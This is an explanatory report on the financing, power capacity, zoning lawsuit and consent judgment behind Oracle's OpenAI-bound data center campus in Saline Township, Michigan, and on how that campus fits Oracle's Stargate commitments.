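# The $16 billion financing of Oracle's data center in Saline Township, Michigan

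## The campus, the companies and how such projects are financed

In April 2026 the developer Related Digital and funds affiliated with the investment firm Blackstone secured about $16 billion to build an AI data center campus on farmland in Saline Township, Michigan, southwest of Ann Arbor. Roughly $14 billion came from selling bonds, and the owners put in the rest. Oracle, the software and cloud computing company, has leased the entire campus. It will install AI chips there and sell the computing power to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Related Digital announced the financing on April 24 (Blackstone, *Related Digital Announces Financing for $16 Billion Oracle Data Center Project*, 2026), and the deal closed on April 30, according to its law firm, Gibson Dunn (2026).

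### Who does what

Related Digital is the data center business of Related Companies, a large private real estate firm. It arranged to buy the land and must deliver finished buildings to Oracle. Walbridge, a Detroit contractor, is managing the construction. Blackstone owns the project with Related Digital, and both put in equity, which earns whatever remains after the lenders are paid and takes the first losses if the project goes badly.

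Related Digital and the Blackstone funds own the campus indirectly. According to Paul Hastings (2026), the law firm for the banks that placed the bonds, they own a joint venture that owns a company called RD Michigan Property Owner I LLC, and that company sold the bonds to pay for developing and owning the campus. In such deals, the company is called the issuer, and Related Digital and the Blackstone funds are called its sponsors.

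Bond buyers provided seven-eighths of the money. The largest buyer was PIMCO, which invests in bonds for clients through funds it manages. Its lawyers at Greenberg Traurig (2026) confirm this but do not give an amount. The Next Web's *Oracle needed the world’s biggest bond fund*, citing Bloomberg, puts the purchase at about $10 billion. Bank of America designed the financing, while Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo advised Related Digital. Those three banks and Crédit Agricole first bought the bonds from the issuer, planning to resell them to investors rather than hold them for twenty years.

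Oracle is the tenant. Its subsidiary Oracle America Cloud Services LLC holds the leases, and the parent, Oracle Corporation, guarantees them, according to the rating agency KBRA (2026). Another subsidiary, Green Chile Ventures LLC, buys the electricity. Oracle will equip and operate the data center, and its customer OpenAI will use it, according to *Oracle is Set to Power on New Data Center in Michigan*, an Oracle blog post (Pitcock, 2025). The campus is one of seven US sites in Stargate, the $500 billion building program that OpenAI launched with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank in January 2025.

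DTE Energy, the local utility, supplies all the power through its subsidiary DTE Electric. The state regulator, the Michigan Public Service Commission (MPSC), had to approve the contracts.

The issuer owns the land and buildings, and Oracle will own the chips. OpenAI, the best-known company involved, owns no part of the project. OpenAI pays Oracle for computing, Oracle pays rent to the issuer, the issuer pays the bondholders, and the sponsors keep what is left.

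### The site

In 2025 Related Digital had an agreement to buy 575 acres in Saline Township and another 500 in neighboring Bridgewater Township, The Sun Times News reported. It planned to develop about 250 of the 575 acres, north of US-12 and just east of Dell Road. Oracle (2026) promises to preserve more than 750 acres of open space, farmland and wetlands next to the data center. That figure must include land in Bridgewater, because the development would leave only 325 acres of the Saline Township site untouched. Daily Press' *Saline data center brings out bigwigs* (2026) puts the whole property at 700 acres, with the campus on about a third of it, which is close to the 250 acres in the earlier plan.

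The main structures are three data halls, the buildings that hold the computers. Each has one story and 550,000 square feet of floor, according to *Saline Township*, the project page of the developer, Related Digital. Together they cover about 38 acres. The companies' press releases usually mention only these three buildings, but KBRA counts four because it includes a separate core building. The site also has two pads for electrical substations. The 2025 site plan had slightly smaller halls, an 80,000-square-foot building with nine generators and a 100,000-square-foot warehouse. The developer calls the campus "The Barn", after a red barn it is keeping at the entrance.

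### Three numbers for the power

Sources give the size of the campus as 1,383 megawatts, 974 megawatts or "more than a gigawatt". A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, or a billion watts. The figures measure how fast the site can draw electricity, and they differ mainly because they count different equipment.

The largest figure is the 1,383 megawatts of demand in the power contracts, reported in the Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center with conditions* (2025). It covers all the power the campus draws, for cooling and lighting as well as chips. The construction magazine ENR compares it with a projected 2026 peak of about 10.71 gigawatts for DTE's whole system, so the campus's demand equals nearly 13 percent of that peak.

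KBRA uses a figure of 974 megawatts. It did not define the figure when it announced its rating, but this is almost certainly the power for the computing hardware alone, which the industry calls IT power. The research group Epoch AI tracks large data centers through satellite images and public filings. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), it calculates total facility power by multiplying IT power by a ratio that allows for cooling and other overhead at peak. Unless it has better evidence for a site, Epoch uses a ratio of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. Multiplying 974 by 1.4 gives 1,364 megawatts, which is within two percent of the contract figure.

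Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* (2026) estimates the campus's IT power at 988 megawatts. Epoch seems to have calculated this by dividing the 1,383 megawatts in the power contract by 1.4, so the estimate probably isn't independent support for KBRA's number.

The press release gives the capacity as "more than a gigawatt", and OpenAI's *Building the infrastructure for the Intelligence Age in Michigan* (2026) gives it as "1GW". Both are round numbers, and the first is strictly true only of total power, since 974 megawatts is slightly less than a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of the seven sites, notes that their published capacities mix the two measures. It lists Saline Township at 1.4 gigawatts after converting everything to total power.

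The largest data center by IT power that Epoch tracked in operation in November 2026 was one that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts. The Saline Township campus, once full, would be close to that. Microsoft is building a data center in Wisconsin with more than twice Saline Township's planned capacity, so the Michigan campus would not be the "world's biggest data centre", as The Next Web's headline put it.

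### What the dollar figures cover

Reported prices for the project also vary, from $7 billion to $56 billion, mostly depending on whether they include the chips.

- $7 billion is the early price. Axios' *OpenAI data center planned near Ann Arbor* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported "more than $7 billion" when the companies announced the project in October 2025.
- $14 billion is the face value of the bonds alone.
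- $16 billion is the cost of developing and constructing the campus, without Oracle's computers. This is what the April 2026 financing pays for.
- $16.3 billion is The Next Web's less rounded total for the same financing. The article calls all of it a "debt package", although by its own account about $2 billion is equity.
- $56 billion is the $16 billion plus another $40 billion for Oracle to outfit the buildings, as Daily Press reported in June 2026. It takes the top of a range: Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk had told CNBC that networking equipment and chips would add $30 billion to $40 billion, according to Planet Detroit (2026).
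- $43 billion is the project's value for property tax purposes. Bridge Michigan describes it as the full valuation, and the township accepted it in July 2026 in place of an earlier $4.8 billion, as reported in WEMU's *Saline Township reverses course, gives full tax break to Oracle* (2026).

The $16 billion financing does not cover chips. Oracle has to find another two to two and a half times that amount for the equipment, which, as Magouyrk pointed out, wears out or becomes outdated much sooner than the buildings.

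### Getting a building without borrowing for it

Oracle will occupy the $16 billion campus, but it did not borrow the money to build it. Real estate and infrastructure projects have long used this method, and a small hypothetical example shows how it works.

Suppose a grocery chain needs a $100 million warehouse but does not want to take on the debt. A developer sets up a special-purpose company that holds only this project. The chain signs a 20-year lease with the company at $8.4 million a year, and the developer puts in $20 million of equity. The company shows investors the signed lease, sells them $80 million of bonds at 6 percent interest, and builds the warehouse. Once the chain moves in, the company uses the rent to pay bondholders about $7 million a year in interest and principal, which pays off the debt in 20 years. The other $1.4 million a year goes to the developer, a 7 percent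 return on its $20 million. At the end, the developer also owns the warehouse free of debt.

If the chain goes bankrupt and stops paying, the bondholders can take the warehouse and look for another tenant. They cannot go after the developer's other buildings, so the developer can lose its $20 million and no more. (The real campus has an exception: Related Companies gives a limited guarantee while construction lasts.)

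The chain pays extra for this arrangement. If it had borrowed the $100 million itself at, say, 5 percent, it would have owed about $8 million a year, less than the rent, and would have owned the warehouse at the end. In exchange, it keeps its borrowing capacity for other things, and someone else is responsible for getting the warehouse built. It still owes 20 years of rent.

Oracle's arrangement is the same kind of deal at 160 times the size. Oracle expected to spend about $50 billion of its own money on capital projects in fiscal 2026, The Next Web reported, and two of the big rating agencies had already given its credit negative outlooks. Having partners borrow for the buildings relieves some of that strain. Oracle's partners have also borrowed about $38 billion for campuses in Texas and Wisconsin and $18 billion for one in New Mexico. Lenders have become used to such deals. KBRA's *Data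 Centers* (2026), a January report on the market, counts almost $100 billion of data center debt that the agency had rated since its previous report on the subject.

The structure protects the sponsors' other property from the debt much more effectively than it protects the bondholders from Oracle's troubles, because the campus's cash flow is Oracle's rent. KBRA lists a decline in the tenant's credit quality among the factors that could lower the bonds' rating. The Next Web is therefore wrong to describe the bondholders as lending against the facility's cash flows "rather than the creditworthiness" of Oracle.

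### The terms of a bond and a lease

A bond's par is its face value, the sum the borrower promises to repay. Traders quote bond prices as a percentage of par, so a price of 95 means 95 cents on the dollar. The coupon is the fixed interest rate on par. A $1,000 bond with a 6 percent coupon pays $60 a year, whatever happens to its price.

The yield is the return to someone who buys at today's price. Suppose the $1,000 bond has 20 years to run, repays its par in one sum at the end, and sells at 95. The buyer pays $950, collects $60 a year and gains another $50 at maturity, for a yield of about 6.45 percent. A lower price therefore means a higher yield. Bond prices usually fall because investors want a higher return for the risk or because interest rates in general have risen.

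To separate those two causes, investors look at the spread, which is the bond's yield minus that of a benchmark, typically US government debt of similar length. If the government bond yields 4.5 percent, the spread here is 1.95 percentage points, or 195 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The issuer's own bonds carry a 7.5 percent coupon. They are senior secured notes, which means their holders have first claim on the pledged property and its income.

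All four of Oracle's leases are triple-net, meaning that the tenant pays the taxes, insurance, maintenance and operating costs as well as the rent. Lenders like triple-net leases because the special-purpose company doesn't have to spend any of the rent on those costs. If the grocery chain's landlord had to pay $2 million for a new roof one year, it would have only $6.4 million of the rent left to cover the $7 million it owed bondholders.

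Lenders measure that margin with the debt service coverage ratio, which is the cash available to pay debt divided by the interest and principal due. For the warehouse it is 8.4 divided by 7, or 1.2, so the cash could fall by about 17 percent before the company missed a payment. KBRA expects the campus's ratio to average 1.14, which leaves room for a fall of about 12 percent.

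## The township's refusal, the lawsuit and the settlement, September 2025 to early 2026

Saline Township is a farming community of about 2,300 people. Its elected board of five decides how owners may use their land. The site Related Digital wanted was zoned A-1, which allows farms and houses on large lots. A data center needed I-1 zoning, for industry and research, and no land in the township had it.

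In July 2025 the company applied for a conditional rezoning, which would make the land industrial for one use only, under conditions the township could enforce. "We weren't looking for a data center," the township's attorney, Fred Lucas, told The Sun Times News. The planning commission, which reviews such requests before the board does, voted unanimously against the rezoning, according to WEMU's *Saline Township rejects data center rezoning* (2025).

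On September 10 the board also refused the rezoning, by four votes to one, in front of more than 100 people. Of the 24 residents who spoke, 21 opposed it, as Sheldon reported in *Saline Township Board Denies Rezoning Request for Data Center*. Treasurer Jennifer Zink moved to refuse the request and read out the reasons. The township's master plan, its long-term guide to land use, reserves the site for farming, and the campus would take at least 250 acres of farmland. Noise would affect the neighbors, and the fire department might lack the equipment or training for an emergency at a data center. Zink added that vacant land was available in areas planned for industry, and that demand for data centers was regional rather than specific to the township. Clerk Kelly Marion cast the only vote against the motion.

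### The claim of exclusionary zoning

Related Digital and the landowners sued two days after the vote, on Friday, September 12. Planet Detroit and Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court* both give that date, and the township clerk also remembers a two-day gap. The Saline Post's *Related Digital, Landowners Sue Saline Township for Rezoning Denial* is probably wrong to put the suit's arrival on a Wednesday, which would be either the day of the vote or a week later.

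The lead plaintiff was RD Michigan Property Owner I LLC, the company that sold the campus's bonds seven months later. The owners of the farmland, the Finkbeiner and Wilkin families and a company called Feldkamp Siblings, joined the suit. The plaintiffs asked the Washtenaw County Circuit Court for an injunction to stop the township from interfering with their plans. In excerpts from the complaint published by The Sun Times News (2025), they argued that the refusal was arbitrary, violated due process and, most dangerously for the township, amounted to exclusionary zoning.

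Rules against exclusionary zoning began as a way to stop towns from keeping out poorer or minority residents. Michigan's rule also protects businesses. Section 207 of the *Michigan Zoning Enabling Act* (2006) bars a local government from totally prohibiting a land use if there is a "demonstrated need" for it in the community or the surrounding area. The rule does not apply if the use is unlawful or the community has no appropriate place for it.

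Total prohibition was the easier part to show. The township had no data centers and no land zoned I-1, and the plaintiffs said its future land use map set none aside. The zoning ordinance included an I-1 category, but the plaintiffs' lawyers called it "mere window dressing" because it applied to no land. They also cited a 1974 Michigan case, *Kropf v. Sterling Heights*, for the principle that totally excluding a legitimate use carries "a strong taint of unlawful discrimination".

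The board had weakened its own position on need. Zink's motion gave regional demand as a reason to refuse, but section 207 counts need in the surrounding area. David Landry, a lawyer who specialized in such cases and represented the township, said that area could reasonably include all of Washtenaw County. The motion also referred to vacant land suitable for industry, which made it harder to claim that the township had no appropriate place for a data center. However, section 207 does not define a demonstrated need, so a judge might still have decided that developers' demand for sites was not enough.

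Related Digital also presented the suit as a matter of property rights. Its spokesperson, Natalie Ravitz, called the decision an "arbitrary refusal to permit a legitimate and economically feasible land use" and said it denied the landowners, whom she described as Saline residents, a reasonable choice about their own property. The company wanted this farmland partly because high-voltage transmission lines with enough unused capacity for the project already crossed it. The plaintiffs said this was probably the site's most important feature, Planet Detroit reported.

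### Why the board settled

On September 24 Lucas told about 80 residents that the township could fight the suit or negotiate. Landry, who represented the township on behalf of its insurer, said exclusionary zoning was difficult to disprove "unless there's a severe impact on your infrastructure".

If the township lost, the court could let the data center go ahead without the concessions Lucas had already negotiated, such as limits on water use. The plaintiffs' attorney had also warned that they might add a claim for money damages, which Inside Climate News later clarified would go to the landowners. Lucas said a court had recently ordered a township in northern Michigan to pay $50 million in a zoning dispute, which he called rare but possible. The same sum would come to about $22,000 per resident in Saline Township. The township's insurance for zoning cases was capped at $500,000, and legal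 fees alone could use up much of that. Trustee Tom Hammond said a defeat would have forced the board to raise taxes.

Lucas said that even if the township won the lawsuit, the landowners could still develop the farm, possibly even as a data center. They had already withdrawn it from the state's farmland preservation program, which he took as proof that they did not intend to keep farming.

Lucas also worried that the developer might bring in a public university as a partner. Public universities in Michigan are exempt from local zoning, so the township could have ended up with a data center but no tax revenue and no control over the site. The concern was plausible because Stephen Ross, the founder of Related Companies, is a prominent donor to the University of Michigan, which was planning a $1.2 billion data center elsewhere in the county.

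On October 1 the board and the planning commission spent more than two hours in closed session with the two attorneys. When the meeting reopened, Landry went through the proposed terms and the board voted 4–1 to settle, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*. Zink, Hammond and Trustee Dean Marion, who had voted against the rezoning three weeks earlier, joined Kelly Marion in voting yes. Supervisor James Marion voted against settling. He told Inside Climate News that if the township lost in court, "we'll cross that bridge when we come to it".

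In WEMU's *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center*, Lucas said the vote did not mean the board supported the data center. Many residents thought the small township had given in to a much richer opponent. Tim Bruneau, a resident who wanted the board to fight, called the suit "bullying". Board members largely agreed that the township was outmatched. "The Township does not have the money to fight these big companies," Dean Marion told an angry crowd in November, as quoted in The Saline Post's *Embattled Saline Township Board on the Data Center*. Zink said the developer had promised to walk away if the board voted no, but then sued. When a resident asked why the board hadn't let the company's October 14 deadline pass, several members replied that Oracle might have left but the landowners would still have sued.

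The residents' account and the company's are compatible. The wording of the statute favored the plaintiffs, and the township could not afford to litigate to find out whether a judge would rule for them. Related Digital could survive losing the case much more easily than the township could, which gave it more bargaining power than its legal claim alone.

### What the consent judgment requires

Related Digital accepted the board's terms. Judge Julia Owdziej signed the settlement, and the court entered it on October 15 as a consent judgment, which is enforceable as a court order. The court can fine either side for breaking it.

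The board had asked for more money before it voted. The Saline Post reported the developer's offer, and Planet Detroit the final amounts:

| Purpose | Developer's offer | Consent judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Farmland preservation trust fund | $2 million | $4 million |
| Community investment fund | $2 million | $2 million |
| Fire services | $5 million | $8 million |
| Total | $9 million | $14 million |

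The Saline Area Fire Department gets $7 million of the fire money, and the Clinton and Manchester departments get $500,000 each. The money partly addresses Zink's objection about emergencies. The community fund can pay for projects such as playgrounds and cemetery upkeep.

Sheldon's *Saline Township Settles Lawsuit As Data Center Project Moves Forward* lists only $2 million for farmland. The higher figure is probably right, because it matches the board's request and Inside Climate News also reports a total of $14 million. Sheldon adds that the first payment depends on the township approving the project's Industrial Facilities Exemption Certificate, which grants a property tax break. The settlement required the township to approve that certificate, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026).

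Bruneau thought the township should have demanded far more or refused to settle, and said the sum was "probably a joke for them". The $14 million is less than 0.1 percent of the cost of building the campus. Related Digital agreed within two weeks to pay 56 percent more than it had offered, so it might have paid even more. Lucas replied that the township would have received none of these protections if it had lost in court.

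The judgment also requires the company to follow its site plan of August 2025 and bars it from expanding the data center or adding a solar farm or a power plant. The township can approve minor changes to the site plan without going back to court. About 200 acres of the site remain as farmland, open space and wetlands, including 47.5 acres of wetlands under a permanent conservation easement. The owner may not sell or lease the property to a tax-exempt organization, which rules out the university partnership that Lucas had feared.

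To protect groundwater, the judgment forbids cooling systems that evaporate large amounts of water. The campus may use water for restrooms, landscaping, humidity control, fire protection and maintenance. The terms the board approved on October 1 also require monitoring wells around the property. If the campus's water use dries up a neighbor's well, the company must pay to fix it. Bruneau pointed out that cooling systems that use less water generally need more electricity, as a University of Michigan report had found.

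Noise may not exceed 55 decibels at the property line, a level Lucas compared to a conversation. If the data center stands unused for five years, the company must return the land to a natural state. It has to set aside between $5 million and $10 million for this, with a review every five years. Even the higher amount is about $6 per square foot of the three data halls, so the reviews could matter if demolition proves expensive.

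### The January rezoning and the lost referendum

In November residents asked whether they could put the project to a vote. Opponents of a data center in nearby Augusta Township had gathered signatures for a referendum. In Sheldon's *Tensions Boil at Saline Township Meeting as Data Center Moves Forward* (2025), Lucas explained that Augusta Township's board had approved a rezoning, which voters can challenge. Saline Township's board had refused a rezoning and then settled a lawsuit through a court's consent judgment, which voters cannot overturn.

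On January 14, 2026, the board rezoned the site from A-1 to I-1 "as ordered by the Washtenaw County Circuit Court", according to ClickOnDetroit's *Saline Township residents frustrated after zoning vote blocks referendum on AI data*. The board apparently wanted the zoning map to match the settlement, which Sheldon's October article had also described as making the land industrial. Residents set out to force a referendum on the rezoning, and on January 28 the board voted 5–0 to reverse it.

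Landry gave the reasons for rescinding the industrial zoning at the meeting, which Sheldon covered in *Saline Twp Rescinds Industrial Zoning, Ends Data Center Referendum Path* (2026). The consent judgment permits the data center regardless of how the land is zoned. If the land stayed industrial and the data center closed, another industrial company might be able to move in, whereas under A-1 zoning the land could go back to farming. Landry also told reporters that a court cannot order a township to zone land in a particular way, so the January 14 vote had rested on a misunderstanding.

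Related Digital called claims that the board had rezoned the property "100% false". It said that the board had only been updating its maps and that a real rezoning would have required public notice and hearings. But the board did vote to change the zoning, and it had to vote again to undo the change. The missing hearings would be a reason to doubt that the first vote was valid.

The timing added to residents' suspicions. The clerk had 15 days to submit a rezoning for public notice, and the board reversed itself one day before that deadline. Tammie Bruneau of the Rural Michigan Defense Fund, a group opposed to the project, said that residents could not hold a referendum without the notice.

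If Landry was right about the judgment, a referendum could not have stopped the data center. A vote against the rezoning would only have returned the land to A-1, which the board did itself. But Robby Dube, a lawyer for the opponents, had argued in December that the township needed to rezone the land to comply with the judgment. By his reasoning, a referendum could have blocked the project, and the board's reversal deprived residents of that chance. Lucas said that case law allows communities to use consent judgments in place of rezoning and that several had done so.

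Lucas had hoped in October that an industrial site would help protect the township from more exclusionary zoning suits. After the reversal, the township would have a data center but still no land zoned for other industry, so a different kind of company could make a similar claim. The board asked the planning commission to study where industry might go, and discussed a moratorium on industrial development in the meantime.

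### Kathryn Haushalter's attempt to intervene

Dube's client was Kathryn Haushalter, who lives 256 yards from the site, according to Planet Detroit (2025). A Marine Corps veteran and mother of five, she had put her life savings into restoring a 200-year-old house on nearly 60 acres. In December 2025 she asked the court to let her join the case as a defendant alongside the township. She wanted the judge to throw out the consent judgment so she could contest the developer's claim herself, as Husse explained in *Marine Corp Vet Draws on Service Experience in Legal Fight Over Data*.

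Her best-known argument was that the board had broken Michigan's Open Meetings Act, which requires public bodies to make their decisions in public. The October 1 minutes show the vote to settle before the board reopened the meeting. Kelly Marion and Lucas said this was a clerical error. Haushalter also argued that the board had never voted in public on the final text of the judgment or authorized anyone to sign it.

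She also made a separate argument about conditional zoning, which Sheldon described in *Judge Owdzie Denies Civil Suit Brought By Township Resident Kathryn Haushalter* (2026). According to her filings, the township's ordinance prohibits conditional rezoning and requires officials to return such applications without considering them. She argued that the board therefore had no authority to consider Related Digital's request, and that the settlement introduced through the court a form of rezoning that the township's own rules forbid.

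Judge Owdziej denied Haushalter's request to join the case on February 20, 2026, saying that she had no right to join a case that was already closed and that she had asked too late. A video also showed that the board had voted in an open meeting. "To say that happened in hiding or in secret just isn't accurate," Owdziej said, as quoted in *Lawsuit aimed at stopping Saline Township data center rejected by Washtenaw County* (Meerschaert, 2026).

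Alan Greene, the lawyer for the developer and landowners, had stressed how much money now depended on the judgment. The developers had paid DTE a nonrefundable $40 million deposit, and $2 billion of specialized equipment was on order, Planet Detroit reported.

The claim of a secret vote was weak, because dozens of residents had watched the vote and anyone could still view it on YouTube. Haushalter's point about the final text was stronger, because on October 1 the board approved terms that the developer had not yet accepted, but the judge treated that vote as sufficient. The conditional-zoning argument never got a full hearing. Dube told WXYZ (2026) that the only issue before the judge that day was whether Haushalter could take part.

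Haushalter then asked Owdziej to reconsider. Sheldon's *Saline Twp. Resident Appeals Denial Of Her Suit To Intervene* (2026) calls this an appeal, but it was a motion to the same court. She argued that Michigan precedent allows people to intervene after a judgment, and that the judge should have let her intervene before weighing the merits of the Open Meetings Act claim. The township and the developer had said she had 30 days to file, but she claimed she had at least 60. Husse dates her original filing to December 13, 59 days after the court entered the judgment, while Planet Detroit dates it to Monday, December 15, 61 days after.

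It is unclear whether the judge ruled on that motion, and there appear to be no reports of a case in the Michigan Court of Appeals by December 2026. The township was still carrying out the consent judgment in July, when it approved the tax certificate.

Haushalter and several other residents had filed a separate suit on January 28, the day the board reversed the rezoning. They sought mandamus, a court order requiring officials to perform a duty that the law gives them no choice about. The residents said that the township's zoning appeals board had failed to hold a required hearing on a permit for fencing and temporary structures at the site, and that the clerk had refused to publish notice of the January 14 rezoning. That suit was still pending after Haushalter's defeat in February. In August one resident and her attorney asked the State Tax Commission to intervene against the tax break,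 according to Michigan Advance's *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break, an attorney argues* (2026).

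## The campus in Oracle's agreement to supply OpenAI, from October 2025

On October 30, 2025, two weeks after the court entered the consent judgment, OpenAI, Oracle and Related Digital jointly announced the campus. Related Digital (2025) said it expected to start building in early 2026, subject to MPSC approval. Jeff Blau, the chief executive of Related Companies, said his firm was developing the project "exclusively for Oracle". The developer said "a consortium of leading private investors and financial institutions" was funding it, which was somewhat premature because the sponsors did not secure the $16 billion until April 2026.

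OpenAI's *Expanding Stargate to Michigan* (2025) presented the campus as the newest part of a national program. Including the campus, OpenAI counted over 8 gigawatts of planned capacity and more than $450 billion of investment over three years. Five weeks earlier, it had counted nearly 7 gigawatts and over $400 billion. The difference suggests OpenAI valued the Michigan project at very roughly $50 billion. That figure almost certainly included the chips, since Axios reported "more than $7 billion" for the project at the time.

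### Stargate and the 4.5-gigawatt agreement

Stargate is OpenAI's name for the data centers its partners build and run for it. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) lists Oracle, SoftBank and the cloud company CoreWeave among those partners. The plan was to spend the program's $500 billion on 10 gigawatts of capacity over four years.

Much of that "investment" comes from other companies, as in Saline Township. They expect to earn it back because OpenAI has agreed to buy the computing capacity.

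Oracle and OpenAI made their main agreement in July 2025. It covers 4.5 gigawatts on top of the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas. In September, OpenAI (2025) described the amount as "up to" 4.5 gigawatts and said the partnership exceeded $300 billion over the next five years.

*OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute* (2025), an earlier article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites the Wall Street Journal for payments of $30 billion a year, half that rate. The $300 billion figure is the better one to use because it came later and from OpenAI itself. It also fits Oracle's accounts. In September 2025, Oracle reported that its contracted future revenue had risen 359 percent in a year to $455 billion, an increase of about $356 billion. A five-year contract at $30 billion a year would explain less than half of that increase.

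The campus makes up between a fifth and a third of the 4.5 gigawatts. Its total power of 1,383 megawatts would be 31 percent, while the one gigawatt that the companies often quote would be 22 percent. The share can't be calculated more exactly because OpenAI has not said whether the 4.5 gigawatts refers to total power or only to the computing hardware. The sites also add up to more than the agreement requires. Before the Michigan site was added, OpenAI had said that three new Oracle sites and a possible expansion at Abilene could deliver over 5.5 gigawatts.

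### Oracle's five sites

Oracle supplies five of the seven US Stargate sites. OpenAI and SoftBank are developing the other two, in Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas.

Most news about progress at Oracle's sites comes from Oracle. Its executives discussed the sites on a call with analysts on September 10, 2026, which Long Yue (2026) reported for a Chinese financial news site in *甲骨文电话会* ("Oracle's conference call"). Oracle gave an update on the two Texas sites on November 20. Independent reporting on New Mexico includes Wheatley (2026), *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*.

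| Location | Capacity | Developer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Crusoe | Six of eight buildings in Oracle's customers' hands by September 2026; "nearly complete" in November |
| Shackelford County, Texas | "Gigawatt-scale" | Vantage | All permits in place; Oracle expected the handover of Nvidia's newest chips within weeks of November 20 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.45 GW | A subsidiary of Blue Owl | Under construction, with a target date of 2028; gas pipeline running late |
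| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Close to 1 GW | Vantage | Under construction; Oracle was still working with regulators on grid power in September 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Related Digital | Under construction |

Abilene is the only one of the five campuses with a long operating record. Oracle began delivering Nvidia chips there in June 2025, and OpenAI has since used the site to train GPT-6 Astra. The 4.5-gigawatt agreement depends on the other four, and the largest of them has the most serious problems.

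The New Mexico campus, called Project Jupiter, will generate its own electricity with gas-powered fuel cells. Its gas pipeline has been delayed to February 2027 because the state twice refused the route, according to Stan (2026) in *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*. Saline Township doesn't have this problem because DTE will supply it from the existing grid.

Clay Magouyrk, Oracle's co-chief executive, told analysts in September that construction in New Mexico and Wisconsin was going well and that neither site affected the company's forecasts for the fiscal year ending in May 2027. He also pointed out that large sites open in stages, so one delay would not cause a sudden shortfall in a single quarter. But a forecast for this fiscal year is little guide to sites that open later. Oracle cannot charge OpenAI for computing it has not delivered, and the New Mexico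 site alone has more than half as much capacity as the whole agreement covers.

### From OpenAI to the bondholders

The money to repay the Saline Township bonds comes originally from OpenAI's payments to Oracle. If OpenAI pays $60 billion a year for 4.5 gigawatts, the campus's proportional share would be between $13 billion and $18 billion a year at full capacity. This is only an estimate, because the companies have not published prices for individual sites.

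Oracle's rent to the issuer has to cover the bond payments. Interest alone is $1.05 billion a year at first (7.5 percent of $14 billion), so the rent on the finished campus must be higher.

Oracle must pay the issuer the same rent even if OpenAI pays Oracle late or stops paying. OpenAI's failure would threaten bondholders only if it damaged Oracle so badly that Oracle could not pay the rent.

Oracle also has more at stake in equipment than in rent. It must buy $30 billion to $40 billion of equipment for the campus. If that equipment lasts five years, it will cost $6 billion to $8 billion a year, several times the interest on the bonds. If Oracle lost OpenAI as a customer, it could probably still afford the building, but it would need to rent the chips to someone else.

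Oracle has also committed itself to the campus for much longer than OpenAI has publicly committed itself to Oracle. OpenAI's $300 billion figure covers five years, while Oracle's electricity contracts for the campus last more than 17, according to Pitcock, and the bonds run for about two decades. OpenAI may well renew, but the longer commitment is risky for Oracle's shareholders. It is good for the bondholders, who have Oracle's promise for the later years.

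A construction delay threatens the rent more directly than a late payment from OpenAI does. In September 2026 Oracle sent the New Mexico developer a notice of force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a party from its obligations because of events outside its control. Wheatley explains that Oracle wanted to be able to delay its payments if the campus missed its 2028 date, not to leave the deal. Blue Owl said the notice did not change the financial commitments to the project, and Oracle said the site remained on schedule.

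Peck (2026) points out in *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* that the notice does not cancel the lease. But she quotes analysts at RBC Capital Markets, who wrote that it "signals the company's own risk assessment has shifted enough to warrant legal cover". Johnathan Owen, a portfolio manager at TwentyFour Asset Management, saw a benefit for bond investors, because nobody wants to pay rent on "a project that doesn't currently exist". That should reassure holders of Oracle's own bonds, but it is bad news for lenders to Oracle's landlords, because the payments Oracle wants to postpone service their debt.

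### Oracle's $664 billion of contracted revenue

Oracle's remaining performance obligations are revenue from signed contracts that it has not yet earned. It reported $553 billion of these obligations in March 2026 and $638 billion in June. In September, Oracle (2026) reported $664 billion as of August 31, almost ten times its total revenue in the previous fiscal year.

Oracle has to build the capacity and provide the computing before customers owe it the $664 billion, so construction delays postpone the revenue. Hilary Maxson, the chief financial officer, told analysts that Oracle expected about half of it to become revenue within 36 months. That would average about $110 billion a year, compared with total revenue of $67 billion in fiscal 2026.

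Oracle does not break the figure down by customer in its results. If almost all of OpenAI's $300 billion is still to come, it makes up about 45 percent of the total. The share was probably higher a year earlier, at about two-thirds of $455 billion. Oracle has therefore become less dependent on OpenAI as it has signed other contracts, unless some of those are also with OpenAI.

The newer contracts seem safer for Oracle, too. Magouyrk said that the more than $30 billion of AI contracts signed in the summer quarter would not require Oracle to raise extra money, because customers were paying in advance or bringing their own hardware. Oracle's cash flow statement for that quarter shows $11.4 billion of customer prepayments of a kind that helps finance its building program. The OpenAI agreement was signed a year earlier, and Oracle is still due to equip the Saline Township campus.

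### Why this is not speculative building, and why it may still be risky

Unlike a speculative developer, who builds before finding a tenant, Related Digital had Oracle as its tenant before investors bought the bonds, and Oracle had OpenAI as its customer. If demand for new data centers collapsed next year, Oracle would still owe rent and OpenAI would still be bound by its contract.

Magouyrk told analysts that 97.9 percent of Oracle's AI chips were in use during the summer quarter. Oracle renewed the contracts that ended that quarter, or resold the chips to other customers, at prices 20 percent higher. Most of those chips were at least four years old. These renewals and resales are probably the best evidence that Oracle could find other customers if OpenAI left, and they weaken the common argument that AI chips become worthless within a few years.

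It is much less reassuring about a default by OpenAI, though. Chips that were four years old in 2026 date from before the AI boom, when Oracle had far fewer of them. Oracle delivered more than 300,000 in the summer of 2026 alone. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would have several gigawatts of computing to rent out at once, probably in a market where other AI companies were also struggling. A signed contract protects Oracle much less against a customer that can't pay than against one that would rather not.

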